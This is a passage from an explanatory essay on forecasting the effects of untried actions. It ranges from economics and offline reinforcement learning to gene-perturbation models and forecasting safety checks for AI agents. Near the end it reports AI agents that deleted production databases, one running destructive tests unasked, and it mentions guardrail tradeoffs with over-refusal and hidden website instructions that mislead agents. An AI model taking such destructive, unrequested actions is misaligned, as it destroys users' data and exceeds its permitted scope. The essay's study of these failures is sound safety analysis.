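| Test servers | 50% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Production servers | 90% | 0% | 0.90 |

The first row matches the average of the 60 logged purges, which is some evidence that the calculation is right. The second row gives the true loss from a production purge, so the prediction for "always purge" is 0.39, whereas most of the usual estimators gave 0.05. The engineer can also tell the harmless world from the disaster world, because the catalogue and the file records would differ even though the log would be the same in both.

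The method even works for reformatting the disks, which no operator has done on any server. If the manual says that reformatting a disk erases everything on it, and one disk holds the only copies of all the needed files, the predicted loss from reformatting that disk is 1.

These predictions assume that the mechanisms work the same way for the untried action, and that the engineer hasn't left one out. At Railway, a prediction that relied on the dashboard's 48-hour delay would have been wrong for the programming interface. Leaving out a mechanism can make the predicted damage too high, as with Railway's disaster backups, or too low. Suppose the catalogue lists a second copy of every production archive, but the copies are on the same volume as the originals and a purge deletes them too. The engineer would predict a loss of zero, but the true loss would be 0.90. If the copies for test servers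 are on other machines, the check against the 60 logged purges would not reveal the mistake.

Still, such mistakes are easier to find than a wrong number from a statistical model. The engineer can look up where the copies are without deleting anything.

### Economists and policies nobody has tried

Governments often want to know the effect of a tax or a railway before it exists, so economists have worked on this problem for decades. James Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, distinguished between evaluating a policy already in force, forecasting its effects in a different environment, and forecasting the effects of a policy that nobody has ever tried. For example, purging production servers is a known policy in a new environment, while reformatting the disks is a new policy. Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*,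 called forecasting a new policy "a fundamental problem in knowledge". According to Heckman (2022), in *Learning from Data*, the key ingredient of a solution is structural invariance, which means that the relationship between causes and outcomes stays the same when someone manipulates the causes, across the whole range that matters.

One of Heckman's examples, from work by Cameron and Taber, concerns college. In a simple model, people enrol if

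$$Y_1 - Y_0 - C > 0$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are their expected earnings with and without college and $C$ is the cost. Suppose an economist wants to know how enrolment would respond if the gain in earnings rose by $1,000, but this gain has never changed in the data. Tuition has changed. In the model, a $1,000 cut in tuition has exactly the same effect on the decision as a $1,000 rise in the gain, so the response to one predicts the response to the other.

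The prediction fails if people react differently to a bill due now than to earnings they may receive later. This is a realistic worry because people tend to respond more to direct costs, such as parking charges, than to indirect ones, such as a car's depreciation.

People can also change their behaviour because of the policy itself. In a paper from 1976, Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the large economic models that governments used at the time. In simplified form, these models predicted the next state of the economy as

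$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, e_t)$$

where $x_t$ includes the government's policy, $\theta$ is a set of numbers estimated from past data, and $e_t$ is random noise. To evaluate a new policy, economists changed $x_t$ and kept $F$ and $\theta$ fixed. But $F$ and $\theta$ summarise decisions by people who try to anticipate the future, and those people will decide differently once they expect a different policy.

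Consumer spending is one of Lucas's main examples. People base their spending on the income they expect in the long run, which they estimate from past income. How much weight they give to recent income depends on how long changes in income usually last. If the government starts handing out one-off tax rebates, people learn that a rise in income is often temporary and give recent income less weight. A model that keeps the old weights then predicts too much spending.

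Lucas concluded that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of a new policy. Some econometricians dispute that this is the usual reason models fail, but the logical point also applies to servers. A model may predict every ordinary night of maintenance correctly and still be wrong about purges. If the agent started purging test servers every night, researchers would probably come to expect it and keep copies of their files elsewhere, and $c$ would rise above 90%.

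Economists responded partly by modelling the preferences and constraints behind people's decisions, which should be more stable than the decisions. Heckman acknowledged that early models of this kind sometimes gave absurd estimates, and that many economists took a 1986 study by LaLonde as proof that such methods could not reproduce the results of a job-training experiment. But when Heckman and Hotz discarded the models that did not fit data from before the training programme, the rest came close to the experimental results.

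A forecast may not need a full model. Heckman credits the economist Jacob Marschak with observing that many policy questions depend only on a combination of a model's parameters, which is often easier to estimate than each parameter separately. To predict the loss from a purge, the engineer needs only $h(1-c)$ and can ignore why customers want their files.

### Forecasting a railway before it opened

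The best-known success is a forecast for BART, the electric railway in the San Francisco Bay Area. Daniel McFadden, who recalled the project in Access Magazine (2002), wanted to test whether his method could predict demand for a new form of transport. The usual models of the time predicted travel between zones of a city from the zones' sizes and the travel time between them, and were of little use for predicting the effect of a new railway.

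McFadden modelled the choices of individuals instead. In his *multinomial logit* model, the probability that a person chooses option $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

where $V_i$ is a weighted sum of the option's features, such as its cost, the waiting time and the walk to the stop. The weights come from choices people already make between cars and buses. Nobody had chosen BART before it ran, but it too had a fare, a waiting time and a walk to the station, so the model could assign it a $V_i$.

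McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975, when BART was running.

| Journeys to work | Actual share in 1975 | McFadden's forecast | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | −4.1 |

The official forecast for BART was about 15%. McFadden's was off by only 0.1 percentage points, but this was partly luck, since his predictions for driving and buses were off by 4.1 and 2.7 points. He wrote in Access Magazine that his team had been "right for the wrong reasons" to some extent. They had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep using buses. Even so, the team's predictions all had much smaller errors than the official forecast for BART.

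BART's own forecast for 1975 was 258,500 riders, but only 131,400 used it, according to another article in Access Magazine. The same article notes that few forecasts for later railways were as accurate as McFadden's, although his models were available to anyone. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* cites a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of ten federally funded US rail projects, in which forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average. Better models alone may not have fixed this. The official BART forecast contained what McFadden called "a dollop of BART boosterism", and the federal government chose which projects to fund partly by their predicted ridership.

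### Models that learn the mechanisms from data

The engineer and McFadden both wrote down the structure of their models by hand, but an agent can also try to learn a model. A *world model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that predict a single step, models that can simulate a long sequence of actions, and systems that revise their own model when its predictions fail. One property it lists as separating a world model from an ordinary predictor is *intervention sensitivity*, which means that the prediction changes appropriately when the action changes. Without this property, a model of the server log could ignore the action, always predict what follows waiting, and still be right in about 90% of the records.

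A world model lets an agent practise without touching the real system, but the agent may find actions that work only because the model is wrong. In offline learning, nobody tries these actions, so nobody corrects the error. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, addressed this by subtracting a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

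They proved that if $u(s,a)$ is never smaller than the model's true error, and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy never earns less in reality than in the penalised model. One version measures the error as the largest difference between the predicted and the true probability of any event. For rewards between 0 and 1, it requires

$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, $\lambda$ is 99, so an error of one percentage point takes away almost as much as the maximum reward for one step.

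The weak point is $u$, because measuring the model's true error for an action requires trying that action. Yu and colleagues therefore used a heuristic in their experiments. They trained an *ensemble* of several neural networks on the same data, each of which predicted an average next state and the amount of random noise around it. They used the largest noise predicted by any network as the penalty.

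Another method from the same year, MOReL, uses the largest disagreement between any two networks' predicted averages. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the simulation moves the agent to a bad state it can't leave. Disagreement is meant to measure uncertainty caused by a lack of data, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes from randomness in the environment. Yu and colleagues preferred a gradual penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, but the agent may be unable to return after an irreversible action.

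In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested how well such measures track the true error. They trained ensembles on recorded movements of two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. One test used records from other policies. For a harder test, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty, picked those whose performance the model overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the real simulator. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the true error.

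| Measure of uncertainty | HalfCheetah, other policies | HalfCheetah, policies that exploit the model | Hopper, other policies | Hopper, policies that exploit the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

These correlations are high enough to be useful, but for HalfCheetah they fell where the penalty mattered most. Lu and colleagues also found that the better measures can assign high certainty to states and actions far from the data. This is fine if the model is accurate there, as it may be when the same laws of physics apply.

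Networks can also agree on a wrong answer, because they learn from the same records and tend to extrapolate in similar ways. Suppose five networks trained on the server log all carry over the result from test servers and predict losses of 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06 for a production purge. Their standard deviation is about 0.006, but their average is off by 0.85. The largest difference between two predictions is 0.02, so if a purge earns a task reward of 0.5, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 25 for the penalty to outweigh the reward. Training each network on a different random sample of the log would not help much, since no sample would contain a production purge. The networks might still disagree because they start from different random settings, but this is not guaranteed.

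These penalties have had mixed results in experiments. MOPO did better than earlier methods on two simulated tasks that required behaviour outside the recorded data, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted it to train controllers for real robots from fixed records. But *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the data include it.

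### Genes that nobody had switched off

Cell biology offers a cleaner test of whether models can predict the effects of untried actions. Researchers can use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to raise or lower the activity of a gene in a dish of cells, then measure how thousands of other genes respond. They can withhold some of these experiments from a model and compare its predictions with the measured results. GEARS, an early deep-learning model, did well in such a test, but *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared it mainly with an older deep-learning model, a simple network model and the assumption that nothing changes.

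In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Nature Methods, 2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders ran a tougher comparison. They tested seven deep-learning models, including five that other researchers had pretrained on large collections of cell data. The first task used data from an experiment that had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. The team repeated this with five random splits of the pairs.

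The main competitor was an additive rule that doesn't learn from pairs at all:

$$\hat y_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_\varnothing$$

Here $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the measured responses to each gene alone and $y_\varnothing$ is the state of untreated cells. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this rule.

The additive rule can't predict interactions, where two genes together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues checked each pair's effect on each of 1,000 measured genes and found 5,035 interactions among the 124,000 possible cases, or about 4%. No deep model was better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change. The models rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were usually wrong.

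In the second task, the models had to predict the effects of single genes that were missing from the training experiments. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average response to all the other genes. Several models gave nearly the same prediction for every gene, so they lacked the intervention sensitivity that Chu and colleagues require of a world model.

The one method that did consistently better was a linear model that used results from perturbing genes in a different type of cell. It was most accurate for genes that behaved similarly in both types. This is Heckman's problem of taking a known policy to a new environment. Similarly, the effects of purging test servers can predict the effects of purging production servers only to the extent that the two are alike.

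Other groups reached similar conclusions. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) beat the best deep models with a simple baseline. *Systema* found that averages did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports the same pattern on four datasets for the somewhat different task of predicting a known treatment's effect on a new group of cells.

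The main objection to these studies is about how they measured error. *Diversity by Design* (2025) asked why an average that ignores which gene was involved scores so well, and *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* argues that common measures such as mean squared error often fail to distinguish good predictions from uninformative ones. It compares 13 measures on 14 datasets. On the better-calibrated measures, deep models beat the average and the linear model, and sometimes the additive rule for pairs. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the question as open and recommends choosing a measure that suits the intended use.

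Plain average error would be a poor measure of a model's predictions for an agent that should avoid side effects. Suppose 995 of 1,000 possible actions are harmless and the other five each cause a loss of 0.90. A model that predicts no loss for any action has an average error of only 0.0045, but it misses all five harmful actions.

### Robots in generated video

A world model can also produce video. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show if the robot made certain movements. The program that controls the robot uses the generated images to choose the next movements, so the team can watch a whole attempt at a task without using a robot.

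The team compared the simulator with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. For familiar situations, it tested eight versions of the control program, using five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. It can therefore help choose between two programs, but its success rates can't be used directly as estimates of the real ones.

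To test unfamiliar situations, the team edited the first image, for example by changing the background or adding a toy, and later rebuilt the scenes with real objects. For the best-performing program, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object to pick up would hurt performance most and that extra objects lying around would hurt it least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86. All the programs did badly with new objects to pick up, which made it harder to tell them apart.

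The team also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. In one generated video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand as it reached. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. When the team repeated these scenes with props, the real robot did the same. This is a useful way to find dangerous actions before a robot performs them near people. However, the paper gives examples rather than rates, so it doesn't show how many unsafe actions the simulator would miss. The simulator also predicted the robot's movements rather than the damage, and people already knew that closing a laptop on scissors may break the screen.

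The simulator has trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and objects sometimes appear from nowhere. The team has not yet produced consistent videos of a minute or more. These limits matter because the damage from a high-impact action may depend on a small detail or appear much later.

### New combinations and new mechanisms

The best predictions involved new combinations of familiar parts. BART was new, but McFadden had data on how people weigh fares, waits and walks. The edited scenes were new to the robot, but its arms and cameras were the same as in the training data. The additive rule used the measured effects of changing each gene alone, and about 96% of the measured responses to changing pairs of genes showed no detectable interaction. Predictions were much worse when the parts interacted, or when the data contained nothing like the new action, as with genes that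 no training experiment had changed.

Drastic actions often cause damage through interactions. Suppose operators sometimes switch off a production server's backups for maintenance, and at other times delete its archive while a current backup exists. Neither action alone causes any loss. The additive rule predicts that doing both will also cause no loss, and a neural network trained on these records may well predict the same. But the formula $h(1-c)$ gives 0.90, because $c$ is zero without a backup. The engineer's model predicts the interaction because it includes the reason each action was harmless by itself.

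Before relying on a model, a company can test it by withholding some of the logged actions, much as the biologists did. For instance, it could remove the 60 purges of test servers and check whether the model still predicts a loss of 0.05. If the model fails this test, it is unlikely to be right about production servers. Even if it passes, it may lack a mechanism that matters only on production servers, such as a second copy on the same volume.

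## Forecasts by people and language models before an action is taken

The operators in the server example have never purged a production server, but many could roughly predict what customers would lose if someone did. An analyst can collect these predictions and use them for actions whose results aren't in the log. Language models can make the same kind of prediction much more cheaply, and some agents now consult one before acting.

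### Adding predictions to the log

In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) studied *counterfactual annotations*, which are experts' predictions of how a recorded case would have turned out under a different action. For instance, a clinician might read a patient's record and estimate how the patient would have done on a different treatment.

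An analyst who adds these predictions to the log as extra records can get a wrong answer even if every prediction is right. Tang and Wiens gave an example with two equally common kinds of case. The outcome is 1 for the first kind and 0 for the second, whatever action is taken, so every policy is worth 0.5. If the log has one record of each kind and an expert annotates only the first, two of the three records are now of the first kind, and the estimate for a new policy becomes 2/3. The same error occurs in the server example. Suppose operators annotate all 4,000 production decisions and correctly predict a loss of 0.90 from a purge. The enlarged log has 14,000 records, 8,000 of them from production servers, and importance weighting gives a loss of 0.54 for "always purge" instead of 0.39.

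Tang and Wiens avoid this by splitting each record instead of adding new ones. The recorded outcome and the annotations for the same case receive shares that add up to 1, so each case still counts once. With $w_i^a$ for the share given to action $a$ in record $i$, and $g_i^a$ for the annotation, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{C-IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[w_i^{a_i}\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_+(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i+\sum_{a\neq a_i} w_i^{a}\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s_i)}{\pi_+(a\mid s_i)}\,g_i^{a}\right]$$

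Here $\pi_+(a \mid s)$ replaces the logging probability. It is the average share of weight that action $a$ receives in situation $s$, from real outcomes and annotations combined. If every production record gives half its weight to what the operator did and half to the annotated purge, $\pi_+$ for a production purge is 0.5. The purge's importance weight is then 2, and multiplying it by the annotation's share of one half gives 1, so each annotation counts once. The estimate for "always purge" is $0.03 + 0.4g$, where $g$ is the average predicted loss from a production purge. With $g = 0.90$, the estimate is 0.39, which is correct.

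Operators don't need to annotate every decision. If they annotate a random 400 of the 4,000, each annotation counts ten times and the estimate is right on average. But if they skip the servers they know least about, the 400 may not be representative.

Annotation is harder for experts when decisions come in long sequences. For each annotation, they must estimate an action value, which is the total future reward after the untried action if the target policy makes all the later decisions. An operator asked about a purge on Monday would also have to predict what the agent would do on Tuesday and the result, and a different target policy would require new annotations. Tang and Wiens also considered annotations that assume the usual decision-makers take over after the action, which experts can probably judge more easily.

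### When the experts are wrong

The annotations give the production purge a positive $\pi_+$, so the formula no longer divides by zero. But the only evidence about that action is what people believe about it. If the operators predict an average loss of 0.60 instead of 0.90, the estimate for "always purge" is 0.27, and no record can correct it.

In *CANDOR*, Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to use annotations that may be wrong. They started from the doubly robust estimator, which combines an outcome model with a weighted correction, and tried adding the annotations to the model, the correction, or both. They proved that adding them only to the model keeps the estimator unbiased even if the annotations are biased, as long as the analyst knows the logging probabilities and the original log has overlap. In the other two versions, annotation errors carry over into the estimate.

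The difference can be large. For example, suppose operators annotate every test-server decision in which nobody purged, and wrongly predict that a purge would have caused a loss of 0.20. The 60 real purges caused an average loss of 0.05.

- If the annotations go only into the model, the usual doubly robust correction brings the estimate back to 0.05.
- If the annotations go into the correction with equal shares, the 5,940 predictions swamp the 60 real results, and the estimate is about 0.20.

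Ignoring the operators altogether would also have given 0.05. Mandyam and colleagues likewise warned that imperfect annotations can be worse than none. In their experiments on simulated and real medical data, the model-only version performed best.

The proof doesn't apply to a production purge, however, because the log contains no real purges to correct the model. If the predicted loss is 0.60 and the model is flexible enough to fit it, all three versions give 0.27. The choice of estimator protects against bad annotations only for actions that someone has tried at least occasionally.

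Random errors matter less than shared ones because they mostly average out. If each of the 4,000 annotations has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard error of only about 0.005. But operators talk to each other and read the same backup catalogue. If the catalogue wrongly lists a second copy of every archive, they may all predict a loss near zero, and asking more operators would not help.

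### Language models as annotators

Because expert time is expensive, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025), in *APRIL*, had language models write the annotations. The data were hospital records of patients outside intensive care who received potassium or concentrated salt solution through a drip. The language models predicted a patient's potassium or sodium level three hours after the infusion ended, given the patient's condition before treatment, an alternative dose and a paragraph from a clinical reference work on what affects the result. A fixed formula, rather than the language models, converted this level into a reward, which is 1 within the normal range and falls gradually outside it. A linear model then learned from both the recorded rewards and the annotations.

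To test whether this helps, the team needed target policies with known results, so it split the patients in several ways and used one group as the log and the other as the target. When women were the log and men were the target, the two groups had received nearly the same doses, and the estimates were good without annotations. The hardest test used patients on low doses to predict the results of patients on high doses. In that test, annotations reduced the typical error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium.

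The gains levelled off at about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. Pooling annotations from two language models nearly doubled their number but didn't beat the better model alone. Mandyam and colleagues suggest collecting no more annotations once the doses in the combined data are spread about as evenly as they can be. This rule doesn't measure accuracy, so wrong annotations of production purges would even out the server log as well as correct ones.

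The team also checked the language models' predictions, but only for the doses that patients had received. The five models scored 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium, on a scale from 0 to 1, at predicting whether a patient's level would be below, within or above the normal range. Nobody can check the predictions for other doses this way, so they are extrapolations. A model might even score fairly well by assuming that a patient's level stays close to the last measurement, and that score would be little evidence that it understands what a different dose does.

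The test with high doses is better evidence, because the low-dose log contained little information about high doses and the annotations still brought the estimate closer to what happened. But it was an easy case of an untried action, because Mandyam and colleagues chose these treatments partly for being routine, with established guidelines and fairly predictable responses. The language models had probably read a lot about high doses. The measure of success was also an average that gives little weight to disasters. If the normal range for potassium ends at 5, a level of 7, which can be fatal, still gets a reward of about 0.73.

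### Agents that check a forecast first

An annotation helps an analyst evaluate a policy in advance, but a forecast can also be used to stop a single action at the moment of decision. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built such a check for agents that operate a computer. Most earlier checks judge whether an action looks acceptable in the current situation. Chen and colleagues observed an agent that proposed changing a computer's main Python version to get a project running. The upgrade looks harmless, but it can break other software that depends on the old version, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system.

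SafePred works in a loop:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A language model acting as a world model receives the action, the current screen, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and a list of safety policies. It describes in words what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including any obstacle that can't be undone.
3. The same model lists the policies that these consequences would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
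4. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise it receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else, up to a maximum number of attempts.

The short-term forecast for a production purge might be that free space increases and the archive is deleted, and the long-term forecast might be that the company can't answer its next audit. If a policy forbids deleting the only copy of a file, the purge is blocked, and the agent might propose compression instead. Chen and colleagues ask for one description of the long-term consequences rather than a step-by-step simulation, because errors in simulated screens accumulate with each step.

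SafePred was tested with GPT-4o as the agent on two benchmarks. OS-Harm contains tasks on a desktop computer, and WASP tests whether hidden instructions on websites can mislead an agent. HarmonyGuard is an earlier check that evaluates only the current situation.

| | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policies | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
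| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

With SafePred, the agent became safer and also finished more tasks, so it wasn't just refusing to act. However, there is little evidence on delayed harm, which SafePred is mainly meant to prevent. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent followed the policies in 41 of 44 tasks (93.2%) without any check and in all 44 with SafePred. With a general safety instruction in the prompt, the agent also followed the policies in all 44 tasks, but it completed only one of them.

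*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to agents that operate phones. It screens the user's instruction, then predicts the result of each tap before the agent makes it. On a benchmark of 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks, the published scores for an agent running GPT-5.1 imply that, with the check, the share of high-risk tasks it carried out fell from about 37% to 13%, while the share of low-risk tasks it refused rose from about 1% to 22%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse a harmful action is than an unnecessary refusal.

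SeerGuard's predictor correctly answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about a phone's next screen, compared with 83% for people. Technical, ethical and legal obstacles kept the team from collecting examples of risky actions on a large scale, so it trained the predictor to recognise danger using general safety texts, a small set of risky operations collected by hand, and relabelled recordings of ordinary phone use. The team also had a language model invent ten safe and ten unsafe interactions for each of 100 popular apps. Much of what the predictor learned about harmful taps therefore came from another model's descriptions of them.

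### Whether the forecasts do the work

An agent with a forecasting check may behave better for reasons unrelated to the quality of the forecasts. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues tried to separate these reasons. They ran four agents in three modes: without forecasts, with forecasts the agent could request and use as it liked, and with a check modelled on SafePred that examined the agent's proposed actions and could block them. The table shows the results for digital office tasks. The safety score measures how well the agent stayed within its limits on tools, data and information sharing, and both scores run from 0 to 100.

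| Agent | Safety: no forecast | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: no forecast | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

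Enforced forecasts made all four agents 3 to 10 points safer on these tasks, but substantially lowered completion for two of them. They also raised token use to 6.3 times what it was without forecasts. Tokens are the units of text by which companies usually charge for language models. Optional forecasts doubled token use and made two of the agents less safe.

The results for simulated household tasks were less favourable. Enforcement raised the share of attempts that Zhao and colleagues could confirm as both successful and safe from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but lowered it from 28% to 21% for GLM and slightly for the other two models. Small differences probably mean little. When forecasts were optional, GPT-5.6 Terra never requested one in a household task, yet its share of safe successes was 5.5 points lower than without the option. Forecasts can't have caused that drop, so it must have come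 from chance or the wording of the instructions.

Zhao and colleagues had seven models predict risks in recorded attempts at office tasks, up to six actions ahead, and household tasks, up to three. Because most actions are harmless, the models were often accurate overall even while missing many of the risky ones. Several models caught a much smaller share of the risky actions when predicting beyond the next action, although the decline wasn't steady and was comparatively small for one model.

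Part of this decline comes from the difficulty of predicting the agent's actions rather than their effects. To forecast six actions ahead, the model had to predict whether the sixth recorded action would break a rule, so it also had to guess what the agent would do in between. A model could know exactly what a purge does and still fail to foresee that the agent would purge something five steps later. For a check that runs before every action, the next action matters most, except when harm develops slowly or when the agent eliminates its safe options before the dangerous step.

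In four tests, Zhao and colleagues then deliberately damaged the explanations that came with the forecasts, but left the verdicts on whether an action was risky unchanged. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B unrelated text instead of explanations, its safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The check still blocked the same kinds of action, but the agent had less idea of what to do instead. This shows that blocking accounts for much of the gain in safety, but not that the verdicts could be random. Explanations mattered more for some agents than for others. Gemini's safety and completion scores both fell when the explanations were missing, irrelevant or garbled.

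The researchers also reversed the verdicts, so that the check blocked actions it had labeled safe and allowed those it had labeled risky. Qwen then scored 90.1 for safety and 13.7 for completion, and Gemini scored 100 and 4.7. An agent that can hardly do anything rarely breaks a rule, and the same is true of an agent whose impact penalty has too high a $\lambda$. Safety scores for a forecasting check are therefore hard to interpret without the completion scores.

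In another test, the researchers replaced the forecast with the real result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with ordinary forecasts to 82.4, so better forecasts would have helped it. The other two agents tested this way did no better. Each trial run covered only one action, and the agents still broke rules at other points in the task.

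One household case shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. An agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The check blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator had no way to do this, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predictor again identified the danger but put the risk at 0.45, on the grounds that careful pouring would manage it. That was below the threshold of 0.7, so the action was allowed. The agent poured, and the attempt failed the safety test.

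### Agents that do not ask

Forecasts can't help an agent that doesn't request them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), nine models could simulate an action before taking it. On four kinds of task (navigation, robot manipulation and two puzzle games), the share of attempts in which a model used the simulator at least once ranged from 7% to almost 100%, and was 21% for GPT-5. On questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator, seven of the nine models used it less than 10% of the time.

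For the four interactive tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. But access to it lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged and raised the other two by only one or two percentage points. Requiring the models to simulate first made the results even worse. Agents that ran many simulations tended to do badly, often because they kept planning without making progress. They also tended to simulate only the action they already favoured instead of comparing alternatives.

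GPT-5's results in the two games were an encouraging exception. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% in the game where stepping on the wrong square ends the attempt, and from 6% to 14% in the game where a box pushed into a corner can't be moved back. These are small tests of a model from 2025, but they involve irreversible moves, where checking first should be most useful. The newer agents that Zhao and colleagues tested were also selective, requesting forecasts in 25% to 47% of office tasks but in at most 16% of household tasks.

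### Untried, but described in text

Most of the actions in these tests were untried only by the agent itself. Its records may contain no deleted database, but a language model's training data probably includes many accounts of deleted databases, along with manuals, complaints and advice on how to recover. The model can therefore infer what the estimators based on the log could not. If asked about purging a production server, it would very likely answer that this is dangerous.

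Text is less helpful for the details of one system. A language model can learn from text that a purge empties an archive, but finding out how many of a company's archived files have copies elsewhere requires checking that company's system. Suppose the archive holds 90% of the files people will need and none of them have copies, so the true loss is 0.90. If the model is given the 90% figure and estimates from common practice that half of those files have copies, it predicts a loss of 0.45. This is still enough to stop the purge if the company accepts an average loss of at most 0.10. But if the model's estimate is based on the assumption that any serious company backs up everything, it predicts no loss.

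*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models' predictions depend on information about the particular website or program. In 77% to 86% of cases, three language models correctly picked which of two screens would follow an action, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the models had to write out a whole procedure, another model judged only 50% to 65% of their plans consistent with how the website or program worked. With a relevant tutorial, that figure rose to between 85% and 95%. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database said it had not read the cloud provider's documentation.

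None of these tests measures how well a language model predicts the effects of an action that nobody has described. The benchmarks consist of hazards their designers thought of, and the checks often receive a written list of rules that covers those hazards. A stricter test would use a tool invented after the model was trained, with at least one effect that the tool's name doesn't suggest.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, came closer to this by testing models on tools they had not been trained to use. They labelled each tool in a simulated office according to whether it only reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible, such as deleting an event or sending an email. Before training, a small model with four billion parameters made 94 deletions and sends without asking the user first. Training taught it to ask, but it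 lost much of this habit in an online shop with unfamiliar tools for placing and cancelling orders. Kovalenko and Redchych concluded that the model had linked asking to the names of particular tools instead of to their effects. Including the labels in the tool descriptions helped only a little. Larger models may generalise better, but an agent could well ask before running a command called "delete" and not before running an equally destructive one with a harmless-sounding name.

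### Developers' tests of destructive actions

AI companies have started to test for destructive behaviour before releasing a model. OpenAI included a section on avoiding data-destructive actions in its system card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that the model sometimes took such actions, and users soon reported cases. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, describes a developer who lost a production database after GPT-5.6 Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked. According to Vaughan, all the reported deletions happened when users had given the agent full access instead of confining it to a sandbox or requiring approval.

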